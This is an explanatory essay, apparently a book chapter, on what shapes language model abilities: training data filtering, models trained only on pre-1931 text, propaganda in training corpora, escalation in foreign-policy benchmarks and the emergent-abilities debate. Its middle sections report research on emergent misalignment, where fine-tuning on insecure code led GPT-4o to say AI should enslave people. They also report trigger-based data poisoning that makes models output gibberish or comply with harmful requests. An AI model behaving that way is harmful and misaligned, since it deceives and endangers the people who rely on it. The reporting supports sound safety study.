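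Any filter lets some material through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method called selective gradient masking, in which text labelled as biology can change only a reserved set of weights, which developers can disable after training. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Unlabelled biology text also mainly changed the reserved weights, so disabling them removed some of the knowledge that a filter would have let through.

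### Models that stop in 1930

Researchers can also control what a model has seen by training it only on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its training data contained no computer programs. The researchers also trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web text.

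Models trained on old text and models trained on web text attempted a set of short programming problems in Python, a language that dates from 1991. Each prompt included other Python functions as examples, and a model had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, although they improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

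In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so "a" becomes "f". The model had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. The prompt had supplied nearly all of the code, but the model still had to find the right sign to change. People knew how to undo a shift cipher long before 1931, so talkie may well have read about the idea, but it could not have read about it in Python.

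Talkie may do worse than its web-trained twin at some tasks because scanning software introduced errors into its text, and not only because the text is old. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple corrections raised this to 70 per cent. Talkie and its twin performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie scored lower on knowledge questions, but the gap shrank by about half when the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

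A developer has since trained talkie on a much larger set of modern material, 100,000 records of software agents working on code. The resulting model, *talkie-1930-coder*, solved an average of 20 of 446 real software problems, or 4.5 per cent, in the developer's own tests. That score is low, but a model pretrained only on text from 1930 or earlier can evidently learn to repair some modern programs from a fairly small set of demonstrations. Measuring how much the old text contributed would require training a network with random weights on the same demonstrations.

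All of these experiments depend on the training data containing no text from after the cutoff. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Modern text can get in through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a new introduction to an old book.

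To check for such leaks, researchers measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies this test to 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The results for several historical models were generally consistent with their cutoffs, but the test can't rule out leaks, since a model may have trained on text about an event without being able to reproduce the information. Differences in style can also skew the results, because some texts are harder to predict than others regardless of the years they describe. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese, therefore uses chronicles compiled after the model's cutoff that cover years on both sides of it. It compares the model's results for each year with those of modern models on the same text.

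A small leak matters a lot when testing whether talkie can predict the United Nations, but less for the programming test, because a few facts about the 1940s would not help talkie write Python.

### When the data only hint at something

Training can lead a model to a fact that no training document states. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They further trained finished language models on the distances between known cities and an unknown city, which they identified only by a code number. Each distance puts the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one, and three such circles usually meet at a single point. No training example contained more than one distance, and none named the unknown city.

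The models could then say that the unknown city was Paris and answer other questions about it, such as which country it was in. They did this without any distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. In a similar experiment, models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown mathematical function could state its formula. The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts.

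A search of this training set for "Paris" would find nothing to remove, but the data still determined the answer, as a set of measurements determines a ship's position. The models also needed the geography they had learned in pretraining. To keep a model from learning a fact, a developer may therefore have to remove the evidence for it as well as direct statements of it.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which later appeared in Nature. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model a selected set of questions on quite different subjects. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including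 statements that AI should enslave people. The original model almost never gave such answers.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. In a second dataset, the assistant gave the same kind of code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become hostile. In the first dataset, the assistant was harming people who trusted it, and what that implied about the assistant seems to explain the difference.

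Researchers at OpenAI later looked inside models that had changed in this way. They reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that one pattern of internal activity had a particularly strong effect on the hostile behaviour. In ordinary text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. So the 6,000 examples probably didn't teach the model how a villain talks. It had learned that from pretraining, and the new examples made it more likely to talk that way. (Whether outsiders could cause such a change on purpose is the subject of the next section.)

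Neither dataset fully explains the behaviour. The hostile opinions can be found in the pretraining text but not in the coding examples, and finding them there wouldn't explain why the model began to express them. The comparison with the security class was more informative because it changed only one feature of the data.

### An answer, a method or a new combination

When critics say that an ability was "in the data", they may mean that the data contained the answer. One question in the influence study was when the Beinecke Library at Yale opened. A model can't calculate the year from general principles, so its training data must have included the year or some evidence for it. If developers remove every source, the model can only guess. Theodore Kim's description of language models as compressed text fits this kind of knowledge well.

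The data may instead contain a method. Explanations of how to find a slope are common, and a model that has learned the formula can apply it to two points that have never appeared in an exercise, which a list of stored answers would not allow. Removing one worked example would make little difference. People still supplied the ability in an important sense, because they invented the formula and wrote it down. A test with new numbers can usually show whether a model has learned a method or only stored answers. GPT-J's trouble multiplying by 23 suggested that it had not fully learned the method, even though its corpus must have contained plenty of explanations of it.

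A model may also combine methods that never appear together in its data. Talkie combined the idea of undoing an operation with a notation it had met only in the prompt, and the models that identified Paris combined separate distances with their knowledge of geography. There are far too many possible combinations for any corpus to cover. A thousand methods make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. A model that can combine them reliably will therefore be able to do many things that nobody demonstrated, although people demonstrated every part. (Training by reward may add further combinations, which a later section considers.)

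The boundary is not sharp, because a long method is a combination of shorter ones. A network can also learn a method that isn't in its training data, as a small network did when it learned modular addition.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading commercial models, let alone retrain the models without part of it. They have to rely on tasks that are new to the model, such as the secret games that GPT-6 Astra played. Such tasks are a good test of whether a model is recalling stored answers, but a much weaker test of whether it is applying stored methods.

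## Whether outsiders can change a network through published text

If a network's behaviour comes from its information environment, anyone who can change that environment should be able to change the network. Defence planners have reason to worry about this, because a hostile state can publish as much text as it likes without access to a developer's computers.

Text can affect a chatbot's answers in three ways. A developer may collect it from the web and train the model on it. The chatbot may also find it with a search engine while answering a question, in which case the text works like part of the prompt. The third way is through post-training, which can strengthen, weaken or hide what the model learned from the web. Outsiders have little access to post-training, but it affects how much they can achieve by publishing text.

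### A few hundred documents

Planting text in training data to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean text and running each combination three times.

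To measure the damage, they used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Karpathy's untrained name generator gives 27 tokens equal probability, so its loss is about 3.3 and its perplexity is 27. Souly and colleagues counted their attack as successful if the trigger raised a model's perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

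The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack worked equally well on both, probably because the trigger never appears in ordinary text, so no amount of clean data changes the model's response to it. By contrast, many documents describe the events of the war in Ukraine, so the experiments don't show that 250 articles could change a model's answers about the war.

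The effect was also narrow. The models wrote normally without the trigger. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and similar-looking phrases rarely caused the switch. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior.

When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In those tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, so an outsider might be able to plant examples at that stage too, though researchers have studied this less. No one has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models. The K2 Team's largest model has about 29 times as many weights as the largest one in the poisoning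 study.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots from outside is probably the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, which its researchers published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this only as a "potential intent".

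NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers. A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern and found a much lower rate.

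| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13, of which 5 came from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The difference in wording probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Its 33 per cent is an average over all three, so it isn't an estimate for neutral questions alone. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix,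 *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no links to Pravda sites in the answers.

NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing repeated claims with claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules have a separate category for answers that identify a claim as misinformation, so this criticism seems fair only for the answers with a mild warning. Their complaint that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts is harder to rebut.

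The two audits report much closer figures for how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites. In the Harvard study, nearly all of these links came from Microsoft's Copilot. All 34 answers with such links were to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had hardly covered, and the three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which a search engine finds little reliable material, and see little evidence of successful grooming.

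A data void explains why a chatbot used a Pravda page, but not why someone published it. Lawfare treats voids and deliberate seeding as separate problems that both occur. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda translates almost everything. But a network that publishes about 20,000 articles every two days will fill many voids without targeting them.

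Both audits mainly concern retrieval. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. A company could hardly have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time. The chatbot must have found the article by searching, so its answer is not evidence that Pravda had changed any model's weights.

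An operator can block the sites that bad search results come from, but NewsGuard points out that the network behind them keeps adding new sites and that the original sources stay online. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported these narratives, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model tested as a detector scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such document without a false alarm. Smaller models often mistook an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

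### From a website to the weights

A web page can affect a model's weights only if it gets into a collection of training text and passes the developer's filters. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages.

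The lab also gave the first sentence of known articles to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, to see whether it would continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The lab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. This doesn't prove that Meta had filtered the pages out, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

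Some propaganda failed because Common Crawl didn't capture its text. The websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the lab found only empty pages in the archive. Press releases on the same sites loaded without the script, and the model could reproduce some of them.

The Llama model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the lab couldn't test whether they had affected a model. It nevertheless predicts that the articles "will almost certainly skew" future answers. It also cites the poisoning study and adds that only complete retraining can repair a poisoned model. That claim is stronger than the study supports, since Souly and colleagues weakened the German-switching effect by continuing to train the model on clean text. Developers can also filter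 the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, reports removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions.

### News that a government scripted

The best evidence that outsiders have already changed commercial models comes from text that a government wrote for people to read. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed Chinese state media through several stages. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and from articles in an official app for studying Xi Jinping's thought.

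About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had copied most of this text, and a blocklist of official outlets would miss those copies.

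Commercial models had evidently also trained on such material. They completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media when given the first ten words.

Waight and colleagues tested whether this kind of text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of three copies of Llama 2, a model with 13 billion weights that had been trained on little Chinese. They trained the first copy on scripted news, the second on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, and the third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave the models standard post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the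 same direction.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 documents of ordinary web text both said yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country. The English post-training hadn't removed the effect, which suggests that developers can't rely on their usual later training to correct what a model has learned in another language. But the researchers added the articles in a concentrated batch to a model that knew little Chinese, so the same number scattered through a commercial model's training data would probably have less effect.

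Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models answer differently in different languages, as this experiment suggests they would. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Research assistants who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time, compared with close to 50 per cent for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to praise the government more in that language if the country had less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may differ in other ways that affect what they write. The researchers have since repeated three of the six studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website.

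The researchers think this influence has so far been unintentional. They expect it to be strongest when an institution produces a great deal of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. China's government has spent decades producing such text. The Pravda network also publishes a great deal, but in English it competes with far more text from other sources. If the researchers are right, its sites in languages such as Czech or Finnish are more likely to affect a model than its English sites.

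### Similar text, different advice

Large developers all draw heavily on the public web, so if published text determined how models behave, their models should give similar advice. In their essay *In War and Society, Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, for the national security website War on the Rocks, Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024) wrote that models are "just a mirror of the content they are trained on" and of the question they are asked. They then helped build a test that can check this.

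For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues had experts write 400 scenarios, then changed the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must recommend either accepting the border or sending troops to occupy the disputed area. Such questions have no agreed right answer, so the test can only compare models with one another.

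Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was not among the most escalatory models, although it presumably learned from much the same text as Llama 3.1 8B. However, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that all eight models in an expanded version of the test recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

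A bias shared by eight models from seven companies may well come from text they were all trained on. That shared text doesn't explain why some of the models escalate more readily than others, which Atalan and colleagues suggest is due to differences in training data and fine-tuning. The test can't separate these causes, because the models also differ in size and design, and their companies don't publish all their data.

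*Friend or Foe?* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison of four models that different developers had fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. The researchers questioned them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, such as the denial of atrocities at Bucha. When asked in Russian, the model made for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, while the one made for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly. Later training evidently changed the models' behaviour, but not in the direction one would predict from their intended users. This casts some doubt on James and Brahimi's plan to simulate an enemy by training a model on that enemy's texts.

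War games also provide some evidence. In a 2024 study summarised for policymakers by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one model that may have differed from the others in other ways. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple interventions substantially reduced escalation in a war game from an earlier study. If measures like these can change a model's advice so much, its advice doesn't depend only on what other people have published.

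### How good a mirror?

The War on the Rocks essay contains evidence against its own comparison of models to a mirror. It says that a model asked about nuclear escalation will give an answer "primed for brinkmanship" because Cold War writing was like that, but it later credits developers' guardrails with the "quite pacifist answers" that models give on security. If "content" means published text, the second observation shows that the mirror comparison is wrong, because developers have changed what the model would otherwise reflect. The comparison is easier to defend if "content" also includes the examples people write for fine-tuning, but then it no longer shows what a foreign government could achieve by publishing more text.

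Text doesn't affect a model in proportion to its quantity. In the poisoning study, 0.00016 per cent of the text determined what the largest model did after the trigger, while almost 10,000 archived pages from Doppelgänger left no trace that DFRLab could find. The effect can also spread to subjects the text never mentions, as when 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o hostile to people. An army that wants to know whether propaganda has affected a model's advice therefore has to question the finished model, in every language its officers will use and with the search tools they will have.

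## Whether abilities appear suddenly as networks grow

Before developers pay to train a larger model, they want to know what it will be able to do, and governments want to know whether it will be dangerous. If abilities grow steadily with size, researchers can predict them by testing a few small models and extending the trend. But if abilities appear suddenly, a larger model could gain a skill that the smaller ones showed no sign of.

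### Two curves from 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, "not present" meant scoring no better than chance. They measured size by the number of weights and by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

One of their curves shows scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion weights and about 10²³ operations. The three-digit addition scores given earlier (1, 8 and 80 per cent) fit this pattern.

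Another curve shows scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully. Among DeepMind's Gopher models, only the largest, with 280 billion weights, did better than guessing, scoring more than 20 per cent above chance. But the next largest Gopher model in the comparison had only 7.1 billion weights and used about one forty-third of the computation. Without results from models between those sizes, we can't tell whether the score jumped at a particular size or rose steadily. The GPT-3 family has a similar gap between 13 billion and 175 billion weights.

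The threshold also varies between families of models trained in different ways. On 14 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data and design may explain this. A developer with better data may therefore reach the threshold with a smaller model.

### Ten tokens in a row

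Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect could explain many of the reported jumps. They started from the loss per token, which is −log p, as in Karpathy's name generator. Across a family of models, the loss tends to fall smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

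loss = (N ÷ c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

p = e^(−loss)

share of answers fully right ≈ p^(number of tokens)

Under the first formula, halving the loss requires multiplying N by the same factor, whether the model is small or large. Each row of this table has roughly half the loss of the row above.

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Answers fully right |
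|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.41 | 5.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

A researcher who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress, but if only fully correct answers count, scores stay near zero in the first two rows and then climb rapidly. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably get none or one right, so both would seem unable to do the task.

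Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent. A model that forgets to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once. If it always got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, a p (the chance of getting each token right) of 0.80 would mean that 80 per cent of its answers were right, instead of the 11 per cent given by the formula p¹⁰. The more mistakes occur together, the more the formula exaggerates how suddenly the share of right answers rises as p improves.

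"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using four models from the GPT-3 family that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, scores jumped sharply with model size when each answer was marked simply right or wrong, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. When they added more questions to the tests, even the smallest model got more answers right than chance would predict.

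Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.26 and a wrong one 0.27, it scores 0, but a slightly larger model that swaps those two probabilities scores 1. The Brier score avoids this jump by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). If the remaining probability is split evenly between two more options, the Brier score improves only from 0.73 to 0.71. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied this score to LaMDA on tests where it had shown thresholds, the thresholds disappeared.

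They also report that more than 92 per cent of the threshold abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those two methods. Their demonstration with images is more convincing. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but the researchers produced an apparent threshold by giving credit only when a model classified several characters in a row correctly.

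### What the scoring argument leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues say their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explains the sudden improvements. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because thresholds remained on three tests when they used measures that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, can also turn a small change in the error rate into a large change in the score.

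For many purposes, an answer is useful only if all of it is correct. A password with nine of its ten characters right doesn't work. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that partial credit can mislead. If a sum comes to 8,724 and the model writes 1,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

A smooth measure doesn't necessarily help to forecast the score people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a test in which models unscramble the letters of a word. The number of wrong tokens fell steadily and then levelled off, while the share of fully correct words showed a threshold. The two measures were not very correlated, so forecasting one well would not help much to forecast the other.

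Some thresholds may instead reflect how well a model uses its prompt. Krakauer and colleagues mention research that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to larger models' better in-context learning and to instruction tuning. If so, a small model might have some of the knowledge a test requires but fail to work out the task from two examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

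### Thresholds in the loss

The number of weights is a poor measure of how far a model has developed, because a small model trained on a lot of text can predict text as well as a larger one trained on less. Du and colleagues therefore compared models by their pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

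"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports tests of models at several points in training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The tests measured the share of right answers, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score. On all three measures, performance improved only once the loss fell below a certain value. This is the best reply to the argument that thresholds come from the scoring method, since the last two measures are continuous and the Brier score is the measure that had removed LaMDA's thresholds. The models and questions were different, so both results can be right, with a change of score removing some thresholds but not all.

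A threshold in the loss is useful for forecasting because researchers can predict the loss quite well. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. If a developer knows the loss at which an ability appeared in one family of models, it can estimate how large the next model must be to reach that loss. But researchers can't identify the threshold until some model has crossed it, and losses are hard to compare between families trained on different data.

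Another approach is to fine-tune small models on the task, which Charlie Snell and colleagues studied in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). According to the summary by Zhao, Qin and colleagues in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear earlier at some scales. This suggests that smaller models can have the capacity for a task but see too few examples of it in pretraining. If a fine-tuned small model succeeds, there is reason to expect the ability in larger models without fine-tuning, though one success doesn't show how much larger they must be.

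### Networks of equal size with different luck

Most published curves show one trained model at each size. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of models at each size for some tasks, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote each answer backwards, starting with the last digit, and received markers showing which digits belonged together. The researchers trained 200 networks of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks succeeding on the longer sums and others mostly failing, even though both groups had the same design and training data.

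Random variation between training runs can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Suppose, as an invented example, that networks of five increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning an ability. Networks that learn it score 95 per cent, and the others score 5. A developer who trains one network at each size might get 5, 5, 95, 95 and 95, and report that the ability appears at the third size. Another might get 5, 5, 5, 5 and 95, and report the fifth. The average over many seeds would rise in a straight line, from 14 to 32, 50, 68 and 86.

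The real results were similar. The most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, while the average score rose more smoothly. The share of networks that scored above 20 per cent also rose gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers. Highly successful networks first appeared at three layers or, in the other series, at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most seeds succeeded. In a similar experiment on counting, one-layer networks never managed sequences much longer than those in training, however wide they were. So a task can require some minimum capacity, but that minimum may be far below the size at which one series of models seems to acquire the ability.

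Making a network larger doesn't always make it more likely to succeed. In the counting experiment, the average score fell over part of the range as the networks got wider, then recovered. The average fell because fewer networks succeeded, even though the scores of the successful ones kept improving across the whole range.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously as a network improves. The addition networks still fell into two separate groups, so strict marking did not cause the split.

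Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further. The training text mixed news with MMLU questions in varying proportions, and the researchers repeated the process 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the text, most copies scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the share of MMLU was above 20 per cent, all the copies scored about as well as guessing or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with a 10 per cent share.

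A score near zero on a four-option test means that a model usually failed to give a valid answer. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, so this experiment is weaker evidence that knowledge or reasoning appears suddenly. It does show that a test can require two abilities at once, and that lacking one can hide the other.

Their experiment on English grammar bears more directly on where abilities come from. They trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data fitted both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule gives a correct question. When 90 per cent of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the correct rule, most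 six-layer networks used it every time, while some used the wrong rule every time. Most three-layer networks scored about 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently.

Nobody wrote either rule into the code, and both fit the training questions. People influenced the odds by choosing the other sentences, but the random seed determined which rule a particular network learned. The seed is a source of abilities that the debate between "programmed" and "supplied by the data" tends to leave out.

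### What changes when an ability arrives

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens inside a network when an ability suddenly improves. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with weights saved at 154 points during training. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size.

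They tested four simple skills: copying a sequence, repeating a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. They counted a skill as present if the right token was the model's most likely next one. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded at copying, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the skills earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal between seeds.

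The researchers also tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure. It stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. For most of training, saved versions were 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so the change was fast relative to the full training run but may not have been instant.

At the same moment, the models' attention patterns changed. An attention pattern is how much the network draws on each earlier token when it processes a given one. In the copying task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. It can do this by finding the earlier 8 and copying the number that followed. Before the jump, two of the attention heads involved spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

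To test whether these patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the versions saved just before and just after the jump. They copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier one without changing its weights, first one head at a time, then for the 16 heads with the largest effect. Copying all 16 patterns together gave the earlier version most of the later one's performance. The rest of the earlier network was evidently almost able to do the task but lacked the right attention patterns.

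This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, although the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result. They used a single prompt for each main test. When they tried several copying prompts, the sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The jumps also came at different times for different prompts, so the score on a test with many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability for any one of them.

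To find out why size helps, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each output digit depended on three of 16 input digits, and the network had to discover which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right inputs for another output. When they nudged attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned almost at once. The search was harder with longer inputs and easier with more attention heads. They suspect that each head searches separately, so a network with more heads has more chances to find the pattern.

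Sudden gains of this kind can occur while the overall loss falls smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that a language model learns many separate skills, each one abruptly. If it learns 10,000 such skills at different times, each lowers the loss by too little to notice, and the total looks like a smooth curve.

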